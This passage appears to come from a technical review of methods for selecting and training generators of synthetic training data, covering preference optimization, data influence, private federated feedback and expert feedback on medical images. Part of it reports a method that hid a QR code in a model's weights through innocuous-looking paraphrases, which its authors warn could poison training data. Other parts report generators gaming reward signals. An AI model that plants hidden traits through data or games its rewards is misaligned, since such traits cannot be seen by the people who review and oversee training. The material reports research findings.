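Varied candidates can still lead to a uniform dataset if the judge has even a slight preference. Suppose 2% of candidates are in a dialect, and the scores of dialect and standard outputs each follow a bell curve, with the dialect average half a standard deviation lower. A dialect output would still beat a standard one 36% of the time. Yet keeping the best of ten reduces the dialect's share from 2% to about 0.9%, and keeping the best of fifty reduces it to 0.6%. If the next generator is then trained on the kept outputs, the loss can repeat with every round.

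Training a generator to maximise a reward also reduces variety. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, point out that when several outputs earn the same top reward, a model can get that reward by producing the same one every time. The penalty for drifting from the reference model limits this, but a stronger penalty also keeps the model from learning what people prefer.

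They changed how developers choose the preference pairs for DPO. The usual practice is to pair the candidate with the highest reward against the one with the lowest. Their method, DivPO, uses these steps:

1. The generator writes a pool of candidates, and a reward model scores them.
2. A threshold $\rho$ defines a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. If the scores run from 0.10 to 0.20 and $\rho$ is 30%, the high group contains everything from 0.17 up and the low group everything from 0.13 down.
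3. The most unusual output in the high group becomes the preferred one, and the most common output in the low group becomes the rejected one.
4. DPO trains the generator on these pairs.

"Unusual" can mean that the generator gives the output a low probability, that its words are rare in the pool, or that an AI judge rates it the most different. When $\rho$ is zero, the method matches the usual practice.

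Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. The untrained model called more than 10% of them Astrid. The researchers generated 10,000 people with each model and counted the distinct names, cities and jobs as a share of the valid outputs. The average share was 24% for the untrained model and 8.5% after DPO on pairs generated during training. With DivPO it was 54%, and the quality score hardly changed. The paper reports the gain over DPO as 45.6%, but that is the difference in percentage points, and DivPO's share was more than six times DPO's. The task was easy for DivPO, though, because the reward checked only whether the output had the right format. Every valid person scored equally well, so the method never had to give up quality for variety.

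In a second task, the model listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. Here a reward model scored quality, so quality and variety could conflict. With $\rho$ at 30%, DivPO's words were 74.6% more varied than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower on quality. For the title "The Eyes of the World", DPO produced 31 different words across 16 lists and used "witness" 11 times. DivPO produced 58, with the same average quality score.

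The trade-off between variety and quality was clearer when Llama wrote full paragraphs from these keywords. The stories had 766 different words per title when the lists came from the untrained model and 708 when they came from DPO. With DivPO's lists, the count rose from 737 with $\rho$ at 10% to 814 at 30% and 921 at 50%, while the quality score fell from 0.1625 to 0.1600 and then 0.1528. The quality score for DPO was 0.1638.

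In the keyword task, simple calculations of unusualness increased variety much more than an AI judge's opinion did. Using the generator's own probabilities raised the number of different words by 35% over the untrained model, and using word frequency raised it by 16%. Asking an AI judge for the most and least different outputs raised it by only 2%.

But the calculation doesn't distinguish unusual outputs that are worth having from those that aren't. DivPO's words for "The Eyes of the World" include "perspicacious" and "ennui", which are rare but fill no obvious gap. Rarity also can't help an underrepresented dialect if the reward model scores it below the threshold for the high group.

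### Can a judge keep the best output of each kind?

A developer who knows which kinds of output the dataset needs can compare each output only with others of its kind. Quality-diversity algorithms do this with a grid. Each cell stands for a combination of properties, such as a dark sonnet or a happy haiku, and holds the best example found so far. The program takes an example from the grid, makes a new version, and finds the cell it belongs in. It keeps the new version if that cell is empty or holds a worse example, so a weak limerick can stay in the grid alongside an excellent sonnet.

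*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) describes a version in which language models both write and judge the outputs. For poetry, the grid had five genres and five tones. GPT-4 rewrote existing poems, identified their genre and tone, and rated them from 1 to 10. The total score is the sum of the best ratings in each of the 25 cells, with empty cells counted as zero. After 200 steps, the method scored 130. Asking GPT-4 for 200 poems without further direction scored 76, and repeatedly rewriting the same starting poem scored 99.

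Much of the benefit seems to come from naming the genres and tones to write in, and for a capable generator, a good list of them may be enough. The basic method left some cells of the grid empty, including limericks, so the researchers added a version that told GPT-4 which genre and tone to aim for. That version scored about the same as asking for new poems in randomly chosen genres and tones, with no grid and no rewriting. With an older version of GPT-4, the grid did better than asking directly.

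The grid method's advantage was also smaller with human judges than with the AI judge. In tests with opinion pieces and short stories, it scored 0.772 on a human measure that combined quality and variety. A fixed prompt with three examples scored 0.767, but its texts got a higher average quality rating from people. The human judges were co-authors and colleagues, though they didn't know which method had produced each text. People and the AI judge agreed on the kind of text 83% of the time. Their quality ratings agreed less for the texts that the AI judge scored highest, which suggests that the search had found phrasings that raised the AI judge's scores without improving the text.

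The grid also contains only the properties its designer thought of. If the axis runs from horror to romance, nothing rewards a change from first-person to third-person narration. When the researchers used an axis for whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected the relationship between the two characters.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn the axes from judgements instead. The feedback source sees three outputs and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. This is easier than listing every property that matters. A model then places each output at a point in a small space, so that outputs judged similar end up close together. If the first output is closer in kind to the second than to the third, the loss is

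$$\max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3)\big),$$

where $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the three points, $D$ is the distance between two of them, and $m$ is a required margin. Suppose the margin is 0.2. If the similar pair is 0.6 apart and the different pair 0.5, the loss is 0.3 and training moves the points. Once the distances are 0.3 and 0.7, the loss is zero.

The dimensions of this space become the axes of the grid. As the search finds new kinds of output, the method collects more judgements and updates the axes. In one test, a robot arm had to reach as many positions as possible, and a program that knew the true positions supplied the judgements in place of people. Updating the axes, rather than learning them only once, raised the score for everything found during the search from 54.5 to 72.5 out of 100, compared with 74.8 when the true positions were the axes. For the solutions left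 in the final grid, the updated axes scored 56.4 and the true positions scored 74.8, so the learned axes were still imperfect.

Ding and colleagues also tried the method on pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. For comparison, they generated the same number of pictures at random and kept those that best matched the prompt. The average distance between pictures was 0.517 with the learned grid and 0.405 with that selection, and the grid's pictures matched the prompt slightly better. For "an image of a bear in a national park", one of the learned axes ran from large bears to small ones and the other from rocky landscapes to green ones. DreamSim, a model trained on human judgements, supplied the similarity judgements and also measured the final distances, so a blind study with 50 people is better evidence. Participants found the grid's pictures more diverse 67% of the time, against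 25% for the other set, and preferred them 58% of the time, against 32%.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method at about the same time in *Diversity from Human Feedback*. They ask which two of three outputs are most alike and which two are most different, then fit a Bradley-Terry model to the answers. The model scores how similar a pair of outputs is instead of how good each output is. They report better results than the method of Ding and colleagues on simulated walking robots, but a program again gave the answers in place of people.

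Similarity judgements could in principle reveal differences that nobody had thought to list, such as two dialects that a general-purpose measure treats as the same, but only if the outputs shown to the judges include such differences and the judges notice them. These quality-diversity experiments show that the outputs became more varied, but none trained a student on the resulting collection to test whether the variety helped.

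### Why score examples together?

Most of these rules compare outputs made for the same prompt. A dataset can still be repetitive if different prompts each produce a good example of the same idea. *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this problem for sentences that must combine a given set of concepts. The method first removes poor candidates, then selects for variety among sentences for the same set of concepts, and finally across the whole pool. Models trained on the selected sentences balanced quality and diversity better than models trained on sentences from human annotators.

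Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, studied the same problem using data influence, the main alternative to preference feedback. They compared the effect of training the student on a group of examples with the average effect of those examples measured individually. The two can differ widely because a second example may repeat what the first taught or make the first more useful.

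To show how group effects differ from individual effects, the researchers built groups of examples with almost identical average individual effects but different contents. Some came from a single cluster of similar texts and others from up to 20 clusters. The effects of whole groups varied much more than the individual averages. The researchers then trained a small language model on groups chosen by group effect, by individual effects or at random. With groups of 5,120 examples, choosing by group effect improved results on three tasks that require free-form answers by 16.9% relative to the starting model, compared with 6.3% for individual effects and 4.7% for random choice. On multiple-choice tests, all three methods did about equally well.

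Much of the 16.9% gain comes from one benchmark, the reading test SQuAD, where the score rose from 7.5 to 16.2. On the other two tasks, the gains are 5.4% for group effects, 2.8% for individual effects and 1.9% for random choice. With groups of 10,240 examples, the SQuAD advantage disappears, and the overall gain is 9.1% for group effects against 7.2% for random choice. Judging examples together still came out ahead in both comparisons, but by much less than in the headline result.

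In a further test, Jiao and Xiong paraphrased web pages up to 50 times each to make training data. Of five selection methods that developers already use, only those that considered relations between examples improved on the baseline. Scoring each text alone should fail here, because 50 good paraphrases of one page can all earn a high score. A human or AI judge who sees one text at a time has the same problem.

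*Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (2026) applies the idea in two steps, again using measured effects. It first keeps candidates that help the student on a small set of real, labelled examples. It then adds those that cover something missing from both the real data and the synthetic examples already selected, so a candidate's value falls once the dataset contains something similar. This improved the student's accuracy over competing selection methods at several dataset sizes. With preference feedback, a judge could set a minimum quality, and the same second step could then choose among the outputs that pass.

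### Can developers correct unusual examples instead of deleting them?

Unusual outputs are also more likely to be wrong. Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023), in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, measured this on eight text-classification tasks. They asked GPT-3 for texts with a given label, such as a positive film review, and trained a smaller classifier on about 5,600 texts per task. To increase variety, they raised the temperature or made words less likely once GPT-3 had used them often. Both techniques produced more varied texts, but fewer of the texts matched their labels; a review requested as positive, for example, might be negative.

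Deleting such a review loses an unusual example, while changing its label to "negative" keeps it. When Chung and colleagues used both techniques and then corrected every wrong label, the classifiers' accuracy rose by 14.4 points. Variety also helped more when labels were corrected. The two techniques together raised accuracy over the least varied data by 9.4 points with the original labels and by 17.8 points with corrected labels.

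Chung and colleagues describe correcting the labels as a human intervention, but they used models instead of people. For seven of the eight tasks, a classifier trained on real data supplied the correct labels, and GPT-3 supplied them for the eighth. The results therefore show what an accurate labeller could achieve, without the mistakes a tired person would make. A developer may not need to check every text, though. Chung and colleagues also corrected a sample of the texts, trained simple classifiers on it, and used them to relabel the rest. After 180 corrections, the students trained on the most varied data classified texts better on average than GPT-3 did after seeing a few examples.

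Removing irrelevant texts was less useful. One of the researchers marked 360 texts per task as relevant or not. For the four tasks with enough irrelevant examples, a classifier trained on these judgments filtered out other irrelevant texts. The remaining data had slightly more accurate labels but was sometimes less varied, and the student models did not consistently improve. Chung and colleagues suggest that the filter may have removed borderline examples, which help a classifier learn the boundaries between categories. The filter was imperfect, so careful human filtering might still help.

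Later evidence raises doubts about variety as a goal in itself. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026) compared 11 ways of creating extra text for classification tasks where some categories have few examples. Methods that produced more varied wording did not generally produce better classifiers. The only diversity measure associated with better results was the range of vocabulary across the whole dataset.

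In the same comparison, methods that evened out the categories tended to do slightly worse within each dataset (correlation −0.17). With only 11 methods, this is weak evidence that balancing does harm, and the correlation became strongly positive when the researchers combined the datasets. Still, it is a reason to check whether extra examples of a rare category belong in that category.

AI models can reduce the work of checking. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) trained a system to find relevant international accounting rules, using either 1,616 examples validated by people or 4,930 examples on which three language models agreed. The difference in results was not statistically significant. Human labels gave higher scores on rules that appeared in the training data, while the models' labels gave higher scores on new rules. Because the second set was three times as large, the comparison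 is better evidence about the value of extra data than about which labels were more accurate.

Models can also decide which examples people should check first. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), a language model judged whether English sentences were correctly paired with logical formulas in two datasets, and people started with the pairs it flagged as doubtful. On FOLIO, they reached 90% accuracy after reviewing 20% of the examples, compared with 61% and 76% for two simpler approaches. The pairs that the model accepted made up about half of each dataset and were more than 97% accurate, so a developer could keep only those and skip human review. The researchers warn that this would halve the dataset and might remove a disproportionate share of its hardest examples.

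## How can the generator be trained to produce preferred data?

Selecting preferred outputs does not change the generator. If it writes in a particular dialect once in 1,000 outputs, it will do so at the same rate for the next dataset, and the developer will again have to pay for thousands of discarded candidates. Training the generator can change that rate. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen output in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

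The source of the preference pairs matters. In Lanchantin and colleagues' DivPO, a reward model supplied the scores. Several of the main methods for training a data generator instead use a measurement, most often of how an example affects the student model.

### Rewarding what helps the student

An early example comes from Li, Yu and Xiong (2024), in *Montessori-Instruct*. Their generator was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and their main student was Llama-3-8B, the same model before instruction training. The method works as follows:

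1. The generator writes 1,000 examples, and the student trains on them as a warm-up.
2. The generator writes a probing set of 10,000 examples, each an instruction with an answer. Every request contains eight sample instructions and produces four new ones.
3. The researchers train the warmed-up student for one step on a single example, record how its error on a reference dataset changes, and go back to the warmed-up student for the next example.
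4. They pair an instruction that lowered the error with one that raised it, both written for the same request. This gave 6,792 pairs.
5. DPO trains the generator on these pairs.
6. The trained generator writes 10,000 new examples, and a fresh copy of the student trains on them.

The change in step 3 is the data influence of the example. For an instruction $x$ with answer $y$,

$$I(x,y) = L(D_{\text{ref}};\, m) - L(D_{\text{ref}};\, m_{x,y}),$$

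where $L$ is the average error on the reference data $D_{\text{ref}}$, $m$ is the student before the step, and $m_{x,y}$ is the student after it. If the error falls from 1.500 to 1.497, the influence is +0.003 and the instruction can be a "chosen" one. If the error rises, the instruction can only be a "rejected" one.

The method borrows DPO from preference learning, but its pairs record a measured effect on the student rather than the preferences of a person or AI judge. Li and colleagues call the result the student's "learning preferences".

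The pairs show which kinds of instruction the measurement ranks higher. One chosen instruction was to find the most efficient way to carry a package across a city, given traffic, distance and cost. Two of the rejected ones were to explain artificial intelligence in 100 words and to translate a sentence about a hotel room into Spanish. After training, the generator wrote more instructions that began with verbs such as "write" and "provide" and fewer that began with "translate" or "calculate".

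### Does the measurement work better than a judge?

The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter student. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compared each student's answers with those of a student trained on ordinary Self-Instruct data from the same generator, so this baseline scores 50% by definition. The win rates are adjusted for answer length. On MT-Bench, a test with multi-turn conversations, GPT-4 Turbo scored the answers out of 10.

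| Source of the training signal | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (Self-Instruct) | 50.0% | 6.49 |
| None, but GPT-4o as the generator | 55.0% | 5.92 |
| GPT-4o scores the student's own answers, two rounds | 53.5% | 6.80 |
| GPT-4o scores the probing set, one round | 53.4% | 6.73 |
| Data influence, one round | 54.9% | 6.90 |
| Data influence, two rounds | 56.8% | 7.09 |

Li and colleagues emphasize that data influence scored 56.8%, against 53.5% for Self-Reward. Self-Reward uses GPT-4o's scores to train the student to give better answers, so the two methods differ in more than the feedback source. A fairer test replaces only the influence measurements with GPT-4o's scores. In that test, data influence led by 54.9% to 53.4% after one round. Mehri and colleagues' results on the same benchmark had a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a gap this small may be noise.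 Without the correction for answer length, the gap was 3.7 points, which suggests that longer answers account for part of the advantage.

On five benchmarks with fixed answers, the two signals gave almost the same results. Data influence scored 0.9 points higher on a science test, and the other four differences were under 0.2 points. On MT-Bench, the score rose by 6% in the first round, from 6.49 to 6.90. The headline claim of a 46% improvement appears to express that rise as a share of what ordinary synthetic data had already added to the untrained student's score of 5.60.

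The evidence for changing the generator's weights is stronger than the evidence for using data influence instead of GPT-4o. When Li and colleagues put the most influential half of the probing set into the generator's prompt as examples, instead of training on it, the win rate was 50.6%, hardly better than with no feedback. When they trained the generator to write better answers to given instructions, the win rate was 51.6%. They think instructions offer more room for improvement than answers, because an instruction already determines much of what its answer can contain.

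A generator trained for a student with 1.1 billion parameters also produced data that improved four larger students from different families. A developer could therefore take the measurements on a small model and reuse the generator for larger ones.

### Learning from data the developer may not see

Sometimes the best guide to what a dataset should contain is private, such as the messages on people's phones. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data*, designed a method for this case, called POPri. Their aim was a small model that predicts the next word on a device. The devices, or clients, can't send their texts to the server, and the generator is too large to run on a phone. POPri therefore sends synthetic samples to the clients and gets back only scores:

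1. The server, using Llama-3-8B as the generator, writes ten samples for each of 1,800 prompts. It converts all 18,000 into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and sends these to the clients.
2. Each client calculates how similar every sample is, on average, to its own texts.
3. The client shrinks its list of scores if the list exceeds a fixed total size. This limits how much any one client can affect the result. It then adds random noise.
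4. A cryptographic procedure lets the server see only the total across clients.
5. For each prompt, the sample with the highest total becomes the chosen output and the one in fifth place becomes the rejected output. DPO trains the generator on these pairs, and the next round begins.

After up to 20 rounds, the server generates a million samples and trains the small model on them. The word "preference" again applies only loosely, because a program calculates the similarity and no client reads the samples.

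The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that nobody can learn much about any one client from the result. Take two collections of clients, $S$ and $S'$, that differ in one client's data. For any set of results $E$, the method $M$ must satisfy

$$P(M(S) \in E) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P(M(S') \in E) + \delta.$$

The strictest privacy setting was $\epsilon = 1$, with $\delta$ at three in a million. At this setting, one client's data can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the allowance $\delta$. Since the generator depends on the private texts only through the noisy totals, the server can produce any number of samples without weakening the guarantee.

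Hou and colleagues tested this on abstracts of biology papers from bioRxiv and on speeches from the American, British and Canadian legislatures. Each abstract or speech represented one client. The table shows how often the small model predicted the next token correctly at $\epsilon = 1$.

| Method | Abstracts | Speeches |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the clients' texts | 60.6% | 68.4% |
| Training the small model on the devices | 61.7% | 69.2% |
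| Best samples go into the generator's prompt | 66.3% | 70.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of the generator on the best samples | 64.6% | 70.2% |
| POPri | 68.6% | 71.3% |
| Training on the real texts, without privacy | 72.2% | 74.5% |

POPri closed 69% of the gap between no training and unrestricted training for the abstracts, and 48% for the speeches. It also did better than the two simpler uses of client feedback, changing the prompt and imitating the best samples. Hou and colleagues say imitation failed because the best of ten samples can still be poor, and ordinary fine-tuning treats it as a perfect answer. DPO only requires that it be better than the sample it is paired with.

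The choice of the rejected sample mattered nearly as much as the choice of method. The model scored 68.6% on the abstracts when the rejected sample was the fifth-placed one, and 66.4% when it was the last-placed one. A very poor sample is easy to tell from a good one, so the pair contains little information. A second-placed sample is so close to the winner that the noise may have swapped their order.

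Training for too long also did harm. The synthetic texts started out bunched together, spread out until they roughly matched the real ones, and then bunched together again. They came closest to the real texts in the seventh of 20 rounds.

### What averaging does to clients with unusual data

Each total in POPri is a sum over all clients, and Hou and colleagues report accuracy only for the test set as a whole. They don't say how clients with unusual texts fared. The arithmetic allows an inference, though it is not a result they tested. Let $e_j$ be the direction of sample $j$ in the embedding space, $m_i$ the average direction of client $i$'s texts, and $c_i$ the factor that limits the size of that client's scores. Before noise, the average score of the sample across $n$ clients is

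$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \,(e_j \cdot m_i) \;=\; e_j \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, m_i\Big).$$

The clients' data affect the score only through the bracket on the right, which is a single point at the centre of everyone's texts. The sample closest to that centre scores highest. Two populations with the same centre would produce the same ranking, even if one were uniform and the other split into two very different groups.

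Suppose 95 of 100 clients write in the standard language and five in a dialect. A standard sample has a similarity of 0.6 to the standard clients' texts and 0.3 to the dialect clients' texts. For a dialect sample, the similarities are 0.4 and 0.8. If we ignore the size limit and the noise, the standard sample averages 0.585 and the dialect sample 0.42, even though the dialect sample closely matches five clients' texts. The dialect sample would score higher only if at least 29 of the 100 clients wrote in the dialect.

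Two features of the method probably lessen this. The size limit shrinks a list of high scores more than a list of low ones, which gives extra weight to clients whose data resembles little of what the generator writes. Samples are also compared only with others for the same prompt, so a rare topic can survive if all ten samples for some prompt are about it. This protects dialects less, because the samples for one prompt can easily include both standard and dialect versions.

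In earlier private methods, each private text voted for the synthetic sample closest to it, so a small group could put all its votes on the one sample that resembled its texts. Hou and colleagues dropped voting because most samples got no votes, which left the choice between chosen and rejected samples close to random. This change made DPO work, but it may also dilute the influence of small groups.

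In a more extreme case they discuss, the generator writes only English and some clients write only Spanish. Those clients still have to score samples that are all irrelevant to them, and their scores may reinforce a model that is useless to them. Training the small model directly on the devices avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what a generator can write.

Another approach is to model each group's preferences separately. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes a method that sorts private preferences into clusters and trains a reward model for each cluster. The reward models then guide the generation of new preference pairs. This method produced better-aligned models than approaches that ignore differences in people's preferences. Small clusters may still be at a disadvantage, because the same amount of noise hides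 more of the signal from 50 people than from 5,000.

### Rewarding examples for their part in a whole training run

Li and colleagues measure each example alone and then discard the result of the training step. In a real dataset, an example's value depends on the others, as Jiao and Xiong found when they compared groups. Generating a whole dataset, training a student on it and testing the student would give a more faithful reward. But this method gives only one reward per training run and can't show which examples contributed to it.

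Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, found a way to divide the credit. They call it the Dataset Policy Gradient. Each example's error gets a weight $w_i$ in training. All weights are set to 1, so they have no effect on the student. After training, the researchers calculate backwards through the training steps to find how a slight increase in each weight would have changed the final result. That is the example's reward:

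$$r_i = \left.\frac{\partial\, \Phi(\mathcal{A}(w, D))}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=1}$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure, and $\Phi$ is the goal, which can be any smoothly varying measure of the trained student. If raising an example's weight from 1 to 1.01 would improve the goal by 0.0002, its reward is 0.02. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method, then trains the generator. It compares each output's reward with the average for other outputs to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely.

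The rewards work only if they are calculated with the right optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes in the student's parameters. The simplest rule, stochastic gradient descent, changes each parameter in proportion to its current gradient. Most language models train with Adam, which also divides each change by a running estimate of how large that parameter's recent gradients have been, so an example's effect can depend on the rest of its batch and on earlier batches. With plain gradient descent and a single step, the reward reduces to a standard estimate of data influence. In most of the experiments, generators trained on that estimate failed to reach the goal, while those trained on rewards calculated with Adam succeeded. Thrush and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their rewards approximate the ideal ones for plain gradient descent, but they only conjecture a similar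 result for Adam.

Thrush and colleagues deliberately chose odd goals. The generator, a Llama 3.2 model, had to rephrase Wikipedia articles, and its prompt did not mention the goal. In one experiment, training GPT-2 on the rephrased articles changed a 21-by-21 patch of its weights so that the pattern of increases and decreases formed a QR code that a phone could scan. The researchers ran this experiment only once, using 200 rounds of 98,304 texts each, about 20 million in all. In a smaller version, the weights spelled "67" in 42 pixels, while the articles still looked like ordinary paraphrases. A person or AI judge would have had no reason to object to them, so the result is relevant to how innocuous-looking data can carry hidden traits. The researchers warn that someone could use the method to poison training data.

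### Can a measured reward teach a generator another language?

One experiment comes closer to the problem of underrepresented languages. The goal was to lower the student's error on passages from stories in German, Spanish, French or Italian. The articles and the prompt were in English, and nothing told the generator to translate. It still learned to write in the target language when the rewards were calculated for Adam. In the Spanish run, it seems to have learned the style of the stories before the language.

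Thrush and colleagues then trained students on 10 million tokens from each generator. The table shows the perplexity of the Llama 3.2 student on held-out passages. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Training data | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133.9 | 204.3 | 89.2 | 129.3 |
| Untrained generator | 141.0 | 218.4 | 97.3 | 145.0 |
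| Generator rewarded by a language classifier | 127.7 | 368.0 | 91.2 | 211.2 |
| Measured effect, plain gradient descent | 98.7 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 86.9 |
| Measured effect, Adam | 64.0 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 43.1 |
| Real passages | 43.8 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 29.9 |

The classifier in the third row estimates how likely a text is to be in a given language. The Spanish generator briefly wrote something like a Spanish article, then switched to repeating "en el año" ("in the year") over and over, which was an easier way to score well. This kind of failure is more likely when the score measures only one property of good data.

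With plain gradient descent, the generator did not learn to write in Spanish, yet its texts cut the student's perplexity in Spanish by about three-quarters. So a dataset can lower perplexity without containing the language it is supposed to teach.

The last row shows that training directly on the real passages worked better than any synthetic data in all four languages. This limits the practical claim, because those passages came from the same set of about 2,300 that defined the reward. The generator had also seen plenty of Spanish before the experiment. The results therefore show that a measured reward can get the generator to write in a language it already knows, but not that the reward can teach it a dialect that it writes badly.

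### Training the instructions or the questions instead

Calculating backwards through a training run takes a lot of compute, and many developers can't change the weights of the best generators. Optimsyn, by Fan and colleagues, doesn't need to change those weights because it trains only the model that writes the generator's instructions. For each source document, this model proposes five sets of criteria, and the generator writes a question and answer for each set. GRPO then trains the model to favour the criteria that earned higher rewards. The reward is the estimated data influence of the question and answer if they pass simple checks for format, triviality and safety, and a penalty of 0.1 if they fail.

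The criteria remain readable, so a person can inspect what the feedback has changed. Before training, they contained general words such as "focus" and "short". Afterwards, they more often required completeness, clarity and logical soundness.

Fan and colleagues checked the estimates by training students on random subsets of 2,000 or 4,000 examples. Average influence explained a little over half of the variation in the students' accuracy ($R^2$ of 0.57 and 0.54), so it is a useful guide but has substantial error.

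The main results are mixed. A student trained on Optimsyn data averaged 51.7% on six benchmarks in the humanities and social sciences and 53.4% on six in medicine. The best competing datasets, out of eight or nine in the first field and five in the second, reached 49.5% and 51.5%. But the Optimsyn student came first on only four of the 12 benchmarks and tied on one. The tie was on MedQA, a medical exam whose test questions also served as the reference data for the rewards, so that score isn't an independent test. The competing datasets also came from other generators, many of them weaker than the 235-billion-parameter model used here, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the rewards from that of a better generator.

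The reward for questions in *Ask to Distill* needs no reference data. It compares the student's and the teacher's predictions at each word of the student's answer, and it is high where the teacher disagrees in a way the student can learn from. The score for position $t$ in the answer is

$$s_t = \min\!\left(\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_{\text{ref}}},\, 1\right)\omega_t,$$

where $\delta_t$ measures how far the two models' predictions differ, $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed scale, and $\omega_t$ is the share of the teacher's probability that falls on words the student also ranks near the top. If the models disagree strongly and 90% of the teacher's probability is on the student's shortlist, the score is 0.9. If only 5% is on the shortlist, the score is 0.05. The question's reward adds up these scores, with discounts for long answers and for questions that resemble others in the batch.

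In mathematics, the trained generator's questions raised three students to average scores of 46.2, 51.6 and 64.5. Questions from the untrained generator gave 41.1, 48.2 and 60.8, and an existing collection of real questions gave 43.0, 50.5 and 62.9. The three sources of questions ranked in the same order for three student-teacher pairs in programming and one in tasks that require software tools. Removing the discount for similar questions lowered accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition by 6 points.

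The score is a shortcut, computed without training the student on the candidate question. To check it, the researchers trained the student for one step on each of 1,500 real mathematics questions and measured how much closer it came to the teacher. Disagreement between the models predicted this gain well, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but the correlation fell to 0.39 once the researchers accounted for answer length and the student's success rate and uncertainty.

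Repeating the whole process added little in one programming experiment. The first round raised the student's average from 29.0 to 40.5, and two more rounds added half a point. The students in *Montessori-Instruct* gained more from their second round, but neither result suggests that further rounds would bring steady improvement.

### Judged preference or measured usefulness?

Neither kind of feedback clearly requires fewer resources. AI judgements require few resources and no access to the student's weights. In *Montessori-Instruct*, influence measurements and DPO raised the processing time per example from 0.49 to 5.84 seconds for the larger student. Optimsyn needed about ten hours on eight high-end processors for 20,000 samples. This computation has a moderate cost compared with paying people for their judgements. Training the generator also takes computation, whichever feedback is used.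 In POPri, each round took the server nearly four hours of processor time, compared with about five minutes for the method that changed only the prompt.

The bigger difference is that data influence depends on reference data, while a judge who knows a dialect can compare two outputs without any. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the reference data contained English instructions with GPT-4's answers, so an example counted as useful if it helped the student predict those answers. That may be why the request for a Spanish translation was among the rejected examples. Using GPT-4's answers as the reference may also have helped on AlpacaEval, where a related model was the judge.

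A broader reference set doesn't fully solve this. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) found that influence scores are systematically higher for some tasks than for others, so selecting the highest-scoring data neglects the other tasks. Its method puts the scores for each task on a common scale, then favours the tasks that the selected data has served least. Students trained on this selection did better, and more evenly across tasks, than students trained on the full dataset. The experiments tested selection of existing data, but a developer could apply the same correction to a generator's rewards, with dialects or languages in place of tasks.

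Rewards that don't use a reference set also have weaknesses. The score in *Ask to Distill* is low wherever the teacher prefers words that are not on the student's shortlist, which could be most of the time in a language the student barely knows. The reward would then steer the generator away from questions in that language, even though the student has the most to learn there. This is inferred from the formula, as the experiments covered only mathematics, programming and tool use. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) tested another reward based on what the student learns from the generated data. Training the generator with this reward produced better data than using a frozen generator or a simpler reward, but training on any of the synthetic data made GPT-2 worse at predicting natural text.

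Measured rewards also don't penalize nonsense unless it hurts the measurement. When Thrush and colleagues rewarded their generator for shrinking the student's weights, its paraphrases became strings of unrelated words. Judges can reject gibberish or a false claim, but they can't tell whether the student already knows what a good example teaches. Optimsyn's reward already combines a basic check of each example with a measured effect. A speaker of the dialect, or a model trained on such speakers' judgements, could take over the check, and the measurement would then be used only to choose among examples that passed.

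## Does feedback improve synthetic images of rare cases?

Medical images are a good test of expert feedback because a synthetic image can look realistic and still be wrong. A pathologist will notice a misshapen cell nucleus, even though the error may not lower the image's score on a general measure of quality. The generators in these experiments are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at a time until an image remains.

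### A pathologist's verdicts on bone-marrow cells

An early experiment comes from Sun, Butte and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback*. They trained a diffusion model on real images of 16 types of bone-marrow cell, with 128 images of each type, and then improved it in three steps:

1. A pathologist looked at 3,936 synthetic images and marked each one as plausible or implausible. An image failed if it broke any of seven criteria, such as the size of the cell or the pattern inside its nucleus. About 62% failed.
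2. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these verdicts. They also gave it real images, some with the wrong cell type attached, so that it would learn to reject a well-drawn cell of the wrong type.
3. They retrained the generator on its own images, giving more weight to those the reward model rated as plausible, and on the real images.

The loss in the last step is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{synthetic}}\big[-r(x,c)\,\log p_\theta(x \mid c)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x \mid c)\big],$$

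where $r(x,c)$ is the predicted plausibility of image $x$ as cell type $c$, $p_\theta$ is the probability that the generator gives to the image, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the real images. A synthetic image with a predicted plausibility of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with 0.1. Best-of-$k$ selection would keep one and delete the other. The pathologist also judged each image alone, so this method uses no preference pairs.

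An expert then judged 400 images the generator made before retraining and 400 it made after. The share of plausible images rose from 21% to 75%, with gains for every cell type. It rose from 16% to 100% for basophils, a rare white blood cell, but only from 12% to 40% for monocytes. Each cell-type percentage is based on 25 images.

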